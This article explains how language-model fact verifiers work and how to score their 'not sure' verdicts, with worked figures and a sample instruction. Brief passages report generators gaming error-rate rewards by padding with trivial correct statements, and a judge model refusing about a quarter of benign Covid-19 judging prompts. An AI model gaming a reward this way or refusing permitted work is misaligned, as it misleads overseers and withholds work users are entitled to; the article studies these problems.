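# How reliable language models are as fact verifiers, and how to score their "not sure" verdicts

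## What a model-based fact verifier does

A fact verifier is a language model, or a program built around one, that judges whether a factual sentence is true. Developers use verifiers mostly on text written by another language model. Such text can be fluent but contain errors, and people are slow to check it. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check short model-written biographies. Checking cost about $4 per biography because each contained an average of 26 to 41 separate facts, depending on the model.

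The model that wrote the text is the generator, and the model that judges it is the verifier. First, a program, usually another language model, splits the text into statements, which are sentences that each carry one fact and make sense on their own. The verifier then judges whether each statement is true and answers yes, no or, if the designer allows it, not sure. In the simplest case, the text's factuality score is the share of statements that received a yes. Developers can also use the verdicts to delete doubtful statements, guide corrections, or reward the generator during training.

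The split matters because no single verdict fits a sentence that mixes supported and unsupported information. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, about 40% of sentences were mixed in this way, and a sentence held 4.4 pieces of information on average.

Coverage is the share of statements that receive a decisive verdict, meaning a yes or a no, and selective error is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. If a verifier gives decisive verdicts on 80 of 100 statements and 8 of those verdicts are wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective error is 10%. Neither figure distinguishes accepting false statements from rejecting true ones. The false acceptance rate is the share of all false statements that receive a yes, and the false rejection rate is the share of all true statements that receive a no.

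Some verifiers give a probability instead of a word, so their calibration matters too. Of the statements that a well-calibrated verifier rates 80% likely to be true, about 80% are true. Calibration alone is not enough, because a verifier can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing true statements from false ones. For example, it could answer "60%" to every statement in a set where 60% are true.

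### What the verifier can consult, and what "yes" then means

A verifier that works from memory is given only the statement and relies on what training stored in its parameters. Its "yes" means that the statement is true in the world. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes this as being correct according to accepted truth "in the wider world".

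A model that checks facts from memory alone can greatly overestimate how many are supported. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT, without any evidence, to judge facts from biographies written by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Its verdicts put the share of supported facts at 82%, while human annotators put it at 42.5%. When the prompt included passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's estimate fell to 47.6%. A much smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, judged the same biographies from memory and missed the human figure by only 7.1 points, but random guessing would have missed it by only 7.5. An estimate of the total can therefore be close to the human figure even when the individual verdicts are unreliable.

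In the fixed-evidence setting, the verifier receives a document and a statement, and a yes means only that the document supports the statement. A statement the document never mentions gets a no even if it is true, and one the document repeats gets a yes even if it is false. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) label these verdicts "attributable" and "not attributable". Where the datasets they collected had a separate label for contradiction, they merged it into "not attributable", so a no can mean that the document either contradicts the statement or does not settle it.

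The final verdict can also omit uncertainty that came up partway through such a check. The prompt in *DecomposeRL* (2026) tells the verifier to break a claim into questions and answer "I don't know" when the document doesn't contain the answer, but the final label must be either supported or refuted.

A search-based verifier writes its own queries and reads the results. A "yes" means that the evidence it found supports the statement. People usually treat this as a proxy for truth, and how good a proxy it is depends on the rules for evidence. *DailyReport* (2026) forbids its verifier to judge from existing knowledge alone and normally requires two independent web pages for a "yes", with exceptions when the search finds only one relevant page or finds an official source.

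One system can also combine these settings. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first measures how strongly a model prefers "true" over "false", then has the model explain itself once assuming the statement is true and once assuming it is false. If the preference is strong and the two sets of explanations agree on the facts, the model answers from memory. Otherwise it searches, and it searches longest when both signals are weak. With GPT-4o, this routing reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.76 on the false statements of HoVER, a dataset that requires several reasoning steps, against 0.68 for the best of four competing systems. As a result of this routing, one yes verdict in a report may rest on web pages and another on the model's memory.

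Min and colleagues tied "yes" to a named source because sources disagree and users trust some more than others. Their definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact, and that the source does not contradict itself. Wikipedia biographies come reasonably close to meeting both assumptions, but contested history and literatures full of conflicting studies do not, so the meaning of a "yes" is much less clear there.

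### From P(True) to search agents

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had a model answer a question and then showed it the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigned to (A). Using the same model to generate and verify answers creates difficulties. When their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general. However, the probabilities clustered near 50% and were poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples. Calibration improved with twenty examples.

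FActScore carried the idea from short answers to long texts. For a response with a set *A* of facts and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

score = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of facts in *A*),

averaged over the responses in which the generator did not decline to answer. By human annotation, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. The formula measures precision only, so a generator can raise its score by writing three safe sentences about each person.

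The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced the fixed source with Google Search. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the original version used GPT-3.5 as its language model and came with a measure, F1@K, that also rewards a response for including enough facts. In *FactReasoner*, Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) give recall as the number of supported facts divided by a target *K*, capped at 1, and F1@K as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With *K* set to 20, a response of ten facts, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and scores 0.67. SAFE sorts facts into supported, irrelevant and unsupported, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), which adapts the method. The "irrelevant" label marks facts that don't belong in the answer, not facts the verifier is unsure about.

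Researchers then began using verifiers in training, where speed became a problem. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that skips uncheckable sentences, can take several minutes to check one response. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler method. A verifier compares the whole response with retrieved documents and looks only for contradictions, and the generator receives a reward of 0 if the verifier finds any and 1 if it finds none. A claim that the documents neither confirm nor contradict doesn't lower the reward, whereas FActScore would count it as unsupported.

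A reward based on an error rate also encourages padding. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on training a medical model, warns that a generator can lower its measured error rate by adding correct statements of little value. If 3 of 10 statements are wrong, the rate is 30%. Adding 20 trivial correct statements lowers it to 10%, although all 3 errors remain. The paper addresses this by weighting statements by how much they contribute.

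By 2026, developers routinely used such verifiers in their own reporting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August release for which a grading model with web access looked for factual errors in responses to three sets of difficult prompts. The company measured both the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. Research systems have moved towards verifiers that manage their own searching. In *EAVer* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues trained a single model to group related statements, search only where its confidence is not high, and reuse what it finds. They compared it with models relying on memory and with older pipelines, including VeriFastScore, a trained verifier that checks statements against search results gathered in advance. The table shows how often four of the systems accepted statements that the reference labels mark as unsupported.

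| System | Searches per response | False acceptance, VeriFastScore test set | False acceptance, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, from memory | none | 68.8% | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 41.6% | 35.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best balanced score of the models that Zheng and colleagues ran without search, but it accepted more than two thirds of the unsupported statements on one test set. On FaStFact-Bench, which human annotators labelled, SAFE issued over a hundred search queries per response and accepted more unsupported statements than Claude did from memory. The systems also differ in how they split text and in whether they were trained for the task, so the table does not isolate the effect of searching. All of them had to label each statement "supported" or "unsupported", with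 no option for "not sure", and those not trained for the task leaned heavily towards "supported".

### One sentence, from splitting to verdict

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes the full prompts for a checker that does have a third option. In the worked example, the splitting step turns one sentence about Barack Obama into four statements: that he is an American politician, that he is an attorney, that he served as the 44th President of the United States, and that he served as president from 2009 to 2017.

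In the full process, OpenAI's o3 model lists the statements, and a program groups them into batches of ten. Another instance of o3 receives each batch along with the original prompt and response. It may run up to three web searches per statement, and it labels each one "true", "false" or "unsure", with links, excerpts and a reason. "Unsure" is for statements the model cannot confidently judge, for instance because the wording is ambiguous or the evidence is inconclusive. It should label all four statements about Obama "true".

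Even in this easy case, the fourth statement could cause doubt because it has lost the words "of the United States". Nobody will be confused about Obama, but if the statement were about a little-known person who had presided over both a company and a charity, the verifier couldn't tell which presidency to look up. OpenAI guards against this by giving the checker the original response and telling it not to count errors that the splitting step introduced. Other material comes with no original text to consult. Seo and colleagues give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing identifies what "this" is. When they had a language model screen their collected statements for such problems, it removed about 42% of the examples.

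Min and colleagues encountered the statement that *Cleopatra* (1934) was one of the film actress Julia Faye's notable films. Faye's Wikipedia page and the film's page do not mention each other. Their annotators marked the statement not supported, which is a reasonable inference because Wikipedia tends to list film credits thoroughly. A verifier that can also answer "not sure" might well do so here, because a missing entry is weaker evidence than a cast list that names someone else in the role.

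Evidence can also conflict, as in Marinescu and colleagues' example of two Wikipedia passages, one that supports a statement with probability 0.8 and one that contradicts it with probability 0.9. They start from even odds on the statement and assume that each passage is reliable with probability 0.99. The combined weight is then 0.8 × 0.108, or about 0.086, for "true" and 0.206 × 0.9, or about 0.185, for "false". The factors 0.108 and 0.206 are the chances of 0.1 and 0.2 that the opposing passage leaves open, raised slightly because that passage might be wrong. These weights give the statement a 0.32 probability of being true. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises this to 0.59.

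Their system counts a statement as supported whenever the probability exceeds one half, so a single extra passage that raises it from 0.32 to 0.59 flips the verdict from no to yes, although neither value is close to certainty. *ElementCheck* (2026) instead uses a prompt that assigns "not enough evidence" when some evidence supports a part of a claim and other evidence contradicts that same part, and also when some part of the claim cannot be verified.

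The last possible source of doubt is the step that combines partial findings. *DailyReport* checks one claim through several queries. If any result is false, the verdict is false. If none is false but at least one is unknown, the verdict is unknown. This rule is cautious, and it becomes more so as the number of queries grows. If each query about a true claim had an independent 90% chance of coming back true, a verifier using three queries would judge the claim true only 73% of the time.

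### Two different things called scoring

If a verifier can answer "not sure", there has to be a rule for scoring that verdict. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains a verifier with reinforcement learning and rewards it for matching the reference label, which is "support", "refute" or "not enough info". Declining to answer therefore earns the full label reward when the reference label is "not enough info" and no label reward otherwise. This works when the evidence is fixed and annotators have marked which cases it leaves open. If the reference labels are only "true" and "false", "not sure" never matches, and the grader needs another rule for it.

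The other decision is how a "not sure" verdict affects the generator's score. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a verifier's labels to set the cutoff for a filter that removes weak claims from answers. "Unverifiable" is one of the verifier's four labels, but only claims labelled "supported" count as supported. Under that rule, a text of ten statements with seven "yes" verdicts, one "no" and two "not sure" scores 70%. Leaving the two uncertain statements out of the count would raise the score to 87.5%. The verifier's judgements, and any credit given for its two "not sure" verdicts, are the same in both cases.

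## Deciding what "not sure" covers and how to ask for it

A "not sure" verdict is useful only if the recipient knows what to do next. At least six situations can produce one, and they call for different remedies.

- The evidence is silent. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of 4,568 real claims from fact-checking organisations, give the example that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. A search finds no earlier one, but the records may simply not be online. Newspaper archives could settle it.
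- The evidence conflicts. In another of their examples, a politician called Alice "is a strong supporter of industrial subsidies" but used to oppose them, so older and newer sources disagree. Adding a date to the statement resolves this case. If sources disagree about the same moment, someone has to weigh them or report the disagreement.
- The statement is ambiguous. "David Beckham was with United" probably refers to Manchester United, but Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, a dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia, point out that Wikipedia has many Uniteds, including an airline. More searching doesn't help here, but the text that the statement came from usually does.
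- The verifier doesn't know. A model working from memory may have no record of a minor poet's birth year, although any biographical dictionary gives it. A search tool resolves this.
- The model refuses. When Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two passages better answered a query about Covid-19, it declined about a quarter of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined the same prompts, so a different verifier may be enough.
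- The reply is unreadable. The model finishes its answer, but the program reading it finds no permitted label, perhaps because the model wrote three paragraphs and no verdict. The remedy is to ask again or repair the program.

Software around the verifier can also produce "not sure" verdicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separates cases where the verifier declines from cases where a validation rule overrides its verdict, because the output labels both "insufficient evidence". Developers can tell them apart only if they keep the verifier's original answer.

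A single confidence figure does not separate these situations either. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one with a key detail removed. They tested 16 measures of a model's uncertainty by how well each picked out the answers to reject, on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than chance. The model's stated confidence scored 0.61 on the clear questions, but 0.42 when the ambiguous versions were added. All the other measures also got worse.

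Models can give a reason for their uncertainty, but it is often the wrong one. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a mixture of hard questions and questions with no definite answer. A model could answer, attribute its uncertainty to the question, or attribute it to its own limits. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 72 out of 100 for recognising defective questions and 29 for recognising its own limits. On mathematics, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B scored 84.8 for recognising its own limits, while the reasoning version scored 0. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning leads models to expect that a solution exists, so they attribute failure to the question. Asking for the reason did not reduce accuracy compared with allowing a plain "I don't know". A program can therefore ask for the reason, but it should check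 the answer against what it can observe, such as whether the search returned anything.

### What each set of labels conceals

A verifier that can answer only "yes" or "no" has to guess or give a default verdict when it is unsure, which hides its uncertainty. A "no" can then mean either that the evidence contradicts the claim or that it doesn't address it, as with Seo and colleagues' merged labels.

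FEVER's annotators labeled 185,445 claims as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info", using the third label when no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle the claim. These labels distinguish missing evidence from contradicting evidence, but none covers conflicting evidence, so an annotator has to choose the stronger side or use "not enough info". FEVER also has no label for ambiguous claims, because Thorne and colleagues excluded the 6.63% of claims that annotators flagged as too vague or ambiguous, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered." A verifier in use will encounter such claims and needs a label for them.

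AVeriTeC adds a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". It covers claims on which sources disagree, but also true statements that mislead, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only run unopposed. A reader can't tell from the label whether the facts are disputed or accepted but presented selectively. This matters for a factuality score because the statement about Alice is true. Conflicting evidence and not enough evidence are also rare and hard to predict. Each accounts for about 6% of the test claims, and *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on these classes.

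Two datasets can also apply different rules to labels with similar names. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info", even when they had a sentence calling her Colombian, because people can hold two citizenships. Schlichtkrull and colleagues allow "refuted" for the same claim, because so much has been written about Shakira that a Canadian connection would have been mentioned. They treat a lack of evidence for a claim as evidence against it when the fact, if true, would have been recorded. For example, an annotator checking a claim that the Reserve Bank of India had banned a banknote first found where the bank publishes its announcements, then looked for the ban there.

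The choice between these rules matters a lot for text written by a model, because a model may invent a prize or a former job, and sources rarely deny such things explicitly. Under FEVER's rule, most of these inventions get the label "not enough info". Under AVeriTeC's rule, a verifier rejects more of them, but it will also reject true statements about obscure people if it overestimates how well sources cover them.

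### Asking two questions instead of one

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) replace the single question with two separate calls to the model. In one call, the model decides whether the statement can be verified and ends its answer with "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY". In the other, it decides whether the statement can be refuted and ends with "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE".

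One of their examples is the statement that the discovery of America occurred in 1492. In the first call, the model cannot verify the date because there are different views about who discovered America. In the second call, it cannot refute the date for the same reason, so the verdict is "not sure". For "Penguins fly", the model cannot verify the statement but does refute it, so the verdict is "no".

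The table shows how often each of the four outcomes occurred when Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 400 answers to short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Half of the answers were wrong. Each call ran three times, and the majority verdict counted.

| Verified? | Refuted? | Verdict | Share of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | 22.8% |
| No | Yes | No | 35.7% |
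| Yes | Yes | Not sure | 31.0% |
| No | No | Not sure | 10.6% |

In theory, "both" means the information is contradictory and "neither" means it is missing. The 1492 example doesn't fit this, since the model had information about competing views and still returned "neither". The large share of "both" verdicts may also be partly due to the prompts. The longer versions tell the model to look for positive evidence in one call and to build a case against the answer in the other, so a model that argues well can end up returning "both". On one of the two test sets, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached a decisive verdict on 78% of items with the short prompts and 41% with a longer pair.

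The method uses about twice as many tokens as a single question. Its decisive verdicts were more accurate than those from a plain true-or-false prompt, but the plain prompt had no third option, so some of the gain may come from skipping hard items. Its clearest advantage is that a developer can read the two explanations and see why the model did not commit.

### Choices in the wording

A third verdict needs a definition, because models don't reliably come up with a sensible one themselves. *LLMpedia* (2026), which has a model write an encyclopedia from memory and then checks the result, uses "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". Its prompt reserves "refuted" for evidence that positively contradicts the claim, and assigns "insufficient" whenever the evidence doesn't mention the subject. Without this rule, according to the paper, a verifier treats missing evidence as refutation and counts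 too many claims as false. The definition matters even more in systems like the one in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026), where the model itself judges whether the evidence is sufficient, with no formula for when to answer "uncertain".

Adding detail to the prompt can unintentionally shift the verdicts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 designs and finds that more detailed prompts made nine of ten models stricter, although accuracy was similar. A developer who expands a definition should therefore measure false acceptances and false rejections again.

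Worked examples show the verifier where the boundaries between verdicts lie. *LLMpedia* includes three to illustrate its rule about missing evidence. But a badly chosen example can teach the verifier to resolve ambiguities instead of reporting them. Allen and colleagues, for example, pair the garbled question "Chocolate is made from material" with the answer "Sugar". The sample response states that sugar is an ingredient, but then interprets the question as asking for the main ingredient and labels the answer incorrect.

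The evidence on whether reasoning should come before the verdict is mixed. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the explanation that preceded the verdict made most models less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B often became much less stable, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tests the order directly on open-ended tasks. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, and the critique matched the verdict better in seven. The better match is weak evidence of better judgement, because a critique written second may just justify the verdict already given. Fact-checking requires comparing a statement with several passages, so reasoning first is the safer starting point, at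 least for models that don't already reason before they reply.

A developer can also ask for a probability. The prompt then doesn't need to include the threshold, the probability at which the best verdict changes, so the developer can move it later without running the verifier again. The developer can read the probability from the model's first output token, as Kadavath and colleagues did with P(True), but this can fail when the model doesn't begin with its verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked models to choose between two responses and found that three Qwen3 models began with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, verdicts read from the first token flipped 89.7% of the time when the responses swapped places, compared with 47.5% when the models wrote out their answers. *VERDI* (2026) reports a different problem with structured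 output. When models replied in JSON, at least 99.4% of the token probabilities were above 0.999, so they were almost no use for ranking statements.

The model can instead write its confidence as a number. Earlier work summarised in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) found that these numbers mostly fall between 80% and 100% and are usually multiples of five. Examples in the prompt can also pull these numbers towards the scores they show, and the fact-checking prompt in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tells the model not to reuse the example scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that written and token probabilities are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly on the other.

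The instruction must also specify what the confidence number refers to. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) adds UNKNOWN to TRUE and FALSE as a possible verdict and collects the model's confidence in the verdict it chose. A confidence of 0.9 in UNKNOWN is hard to use because it measures how sure the model is that it can't tell. The probability that the statement is true means the same thing whichever verdict the model chooses. It still can't replace the label, because 50% may reflect balanced evidence or no evidence.

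### Counting refusals and unreadable replies

Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 models 880 items across four judging tasks. Each item came with two instructions that differed only in wording, such as "factually correct" in one and "accurate" in the other. The researchers sorted every reply into three categories: a verdict the program could read, a refusal flagged by the model's provider, or a malformed reply, meaning a finished answer without a permitted label.

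Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on the Covid-19 passages show why it matters to count "not sure" verdicts, refusals and malformed replies separately. Its 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. A program that counted refusals as malformed replies would report a formatting failure rate of 41.7%, but the rate among the 751 calls that the model attempted was 22.4%. Recording all 417 failures as "not sure" would be worse, because the model would appear cautious about the evidence when it had often refused to assess it. Providers also flag refusals in different ways, so a program that recognises only one company's flag will report no refusals for the others.

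Refusals can depend on the wording of the instruction. Bellibatlu and colleagues define a refusal discordance rate, the share of pairs in which the model refused under exactly one of two wordings with the same meaning. Dropping the refusals doesn't solve this, because the wording then partly determines which items remain. Because of refusals on the Covid-19 items, the share of Sonnet's decisions that matched under the two wordings could be anywhere from 49% to 75%. Wording also affected format, with 12% of replies malformed under one set of instructions and 33% under the other.

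None of the 25 models refused on the factuality task, which used general-knowledge statements. The risk is therefore greatest for verifiers working on medical or other sensitive text, where the missing verdicts will cluster on the most sensitive statements. Sonnet did reply "UNCLEAR" a few times on the factuality task, although the instruction allowed only YES or NO, and Bellibatlu and colleagues counted these replies as malformed. If the instruction had defined a third verdict, Sonnet could have given the same judgement in a valid form.

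### A sample instruction

The instruction below is for a verifier that receives one statement, the passage it came from and a numbered list of search results. The program that calls the model, not the model itself, should record refusals and unreadable replies. For a verifier that works from memory, the first line would ask about the model's own knowledge, and "I DON'T KNOW" would replace "NO EVIDENCE" in the list of reasons.

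| Line of the instruction | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the numbered evidence shows that the statement is true. Do not rely on memory. | Fixes what a yes means and keeps remembered facts out of the verdict. |
| Use the original passage only to work out what the statement refers to. | Restores names and dates lost in splitting, without letting the generator's text count as evidence for itself. |
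| List the evidence for the statement, then the evidence against it. | Brings the two-question method into a single call and puts the reasoning before the verdict. |
| Answer YES if the evidence supports the statement and no equally reliable evidence contradicts it. | Stops one favourable passage from deciding a disputed statement. |
| Answer NO if the evidence contradicts the statement and no equally reliable evidence supports it. Also answer NO if a source that would certainly record such a fact does not. | Adopts AVeriTeC's rule on silence, so that the verifier can reject some invented facts. "Certainly" protects true statements about obscure subjects. |
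| Otherwise answer NOT SURE and give one reason: NO EVIDENCE, CONFLICT or AMBIGUOUS. | Tells the program whether to search again, weigh the sources or rewrite the statement. |
| Example: the statement gives 1850 as a company's founding year and the evidence gives 1920. Answer NO. | Shows a direct contradiction. |
| Example: the statement mentions a local prize and the evidence does not discuss prizes. Answer NOT SURE, NO EVIDENCE. | Shows silence from sources that had no reason to mention the fact. |
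| Give the probability that the statement is true, from 0 to 100, whatever your verdict. | Gives the number one meaning throughout and lets the developer move the threshold later. The examples contain no numbers that the model could copy. |
| End with one line containing the verdict, the reason or NONE, and the probability, separated by commas. | Gives the program one place to look, so that it can count any other ending as malformed. |

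Every version of the instruction should use YES for true and NO for false. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew their first benchmark partly because one prompt asked whether a response contained errors, which reversed the meanings of YES and NO, so models that judged correctly under both wordings appeared to contradict themselves.

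## Testing a verifier on statements with known answers

To test a verifier, a developer runs it on a labelled sample, a set of statements whose truth people have determined independently, and counts its verdicts separately for the true and false statements. These counts predict how the verifier will behave in use only if the sample resembles the text it will check. The statements should therefore come from the same generators, cover the same topics, and be split from the text by the same program.

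Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built such a sample in Japanese. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on social media, collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven models, and had another model split the 170 answers into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators checked every claim against up to ten web pages from pre-approved sites, for about $7.50 per claim. They found 929 claims supported and 250 refuted. The pages did not give enough evidence to decide another 559, and the remaining 175 were opinions or otherwise impossible to evaluate. A developer who drops the 559 undecided claims tests the verifier only on statements that people could resolve, which are probably easier.

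Labels also need a date, because the answers to 46% of these questions can change over time. The test should give the verifier exactly the input it will get in use. LLM-jp-4, an open Japanese model, labelled 54% of claims "supported" when it received each claim with the passage that decided it. That share rose to 93% when the prompt also included the original question and answer, even though it was instructed to use them only to work out what the claim referred to. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost much less accuracy from the added text.

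The labels and the verifier's instruction also need to use the same definition of "true". In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 short answers as factually correct or not, then gave language models different instructions for the same task. One instruction treated anything missing from a short reference answer as an error. Under it, GPT-5.4 made 381 false rejections and 4 false acceptances. When the instruction asked about factual correctness, it made 76 false rejections and 47 false acceptances. Claude Opus 4.7's results changed much less, from 84 false rejections and 43 false acceptances to 54 and 58. Under the first instruction, GPT-5.4 was applying a different definition of "true" from the annotators, but a developer who looked only at its error rate would have blamed the model.

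The testing program can also have errors. *SciTrue* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims, at first appeared to judge 99.4% of claim pairs correctly. But the testing program had used a hidden field that revealed which claims belonged together, and when a call failed, it had assigned a default label without reporting the failure.

### Three verdicts against two truths

The table shows invented results for a verifier that judged 1,000 statements, 800 of them true.

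| | Yes | Not sure | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 680 | 80 | 40 | 800 |
| False statements | 60 | 60 | 80 | 200 |
| All statements | 740 | 140 | 120 | 1,000 |

Five measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 60 / 200 | 30% |
| False rejection rate | 40 / 800 | 5% |
| Coverage | (740 + 120) / 1,000 | 86% |
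| Selective error | (60 + 40) / 860 | 11.6% |
| True share of "not sure" statements | 80 / 140 | 57% |

Someone who receives a verdict needs the table's columns, which show how often statements with each verdict are true. Of the 740 statements that got a yes, 92% are true. Of the 120 that got a no, a third are true, even though the verifier rejects only 5% of true statements, because there are four times as many true statements as false ones. A "not sure" also lowers the chance that a statement is true, from 80% to 57%.

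The column figures change with the mix of true and false statements. If the same verifier, with the same rates for each row, judged a sample in which half the statements were false, its coverage would fall to 80%, its selective error would rise to 21.9%, and only 25% of its "not sure" statements would be true. When errors are rare, a larger share of warnings are false alarms. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) calculates that 63% of the warnings from its strongest judge would point to real faults if 5% of the actions under review were faulty, but only 25% would if 1% were faulty.

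The false acceptance and false rejection rates can be applied more safely to a new mix of true and false statements, but only if the false statements are of the same kind. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), seven models checked claims about what court decisions held. They accepted 4.3% of the claims that a decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it never addressed. A test sample made up mostly of contradicted claims would therefore understate how often these models accept false claims in text that mostly contains claims the source never addressed.

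### Why one accuracy figure misleads

The verifier in the table has an accuracy of 76% if "not sure" counts as an error. A program that answered yes to everything would score 80% on the same sample while accepting all 200 false statements. Leaving out the "not sure" verdicts raises the verifier's accuracy to 88.4%, but then a verifier could improve its score by deciding only the easy cases.

Some researchers correct for agreement that would occur by chance. Scott's π is

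π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement depends on how often the two sets of labels, taken together, use each label. For the program that always answers yes, yes makes up 90% of the combined labels, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and π is −0.11. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, compared judges with people on answers to trivia questions. Judges that agreed with people more than 90% of the time could still give a model a score more than 10 points from the human one. When π was above 0.8, the gap was at most about 5 points. Even π merges the two kinds of error into one number, however, and a developer usually cares more about one of them.

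In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models then judged each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback, a false acceptance rate above 75%. Because so little of the feedback was invalid, a judge that recognised exactly 96% of the valid feedback and 25% of the invalid feedback would still be right 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so its accuracy would be about 82%, and a developer choosing by accuracy would reject it despite its better error detection.

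A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because the judges missed many of the same items. At least 26% of the invalid feedback got past all 14. Jain and colleagues replaced the majority vote with a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four judges call it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and kept 95.5% of the valid feedback. They also used each method to estimate the share of a generator's feedback that was valid, and compared the estimates with the human figure. The largest error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge, 4.8 for the majority vote and 2.8 for the veto.

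The judges left 9.7% of the items without a usable label. With those gaps, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points, and it fell to 4.8 only after the data was repaired. The gaps affected the veto much less. But Jain and colleagues needed the human labels to find that four was the right number of votes for a veto, so a developer with a different task would need a labelled sample to choose that number.

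Their second remedy is a regression that models each judge's errors. If *g* is the share of a generator's feedback that is valid, *a* the share of valid feedback that a judge accepts and *f* its false acceptance rate, then

share judged valid = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *f*.

If a judge accepts 96% of valid feedback (*a*) and 75% of invalid feedback (*f*), a generator whose feedback is 90% valid would appear to be 93.9% valid, and one at 80% would appear to be 91.8% valid. The real difference of 10 points shrinks to about 2 because the judge accepts most errors. The regression finds the values of *a*, *f* and each generator's true validity rate (*g*) that best fit the verdicts of all 14 judges on all 14 generators, while keeping them close to any available human labels. Without labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one generator made it as accurate as the veto, and labels for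 five reduced the error to 1.2 points. The method assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every generator, which is false if the judge favours its own output.

Feedback on code is harder to judge than a birth date, and the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the 75% figure should not be applied to current fact verifiers. Newer models make fewer errors, but models with equal accuracy can still differ in how often they accept work that should fail. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) had models decide whether AI agents' work met 2,586 criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all reached 97% accuracy, but they wrongly marked 21, 38 and 51 criteria as met, respectively.

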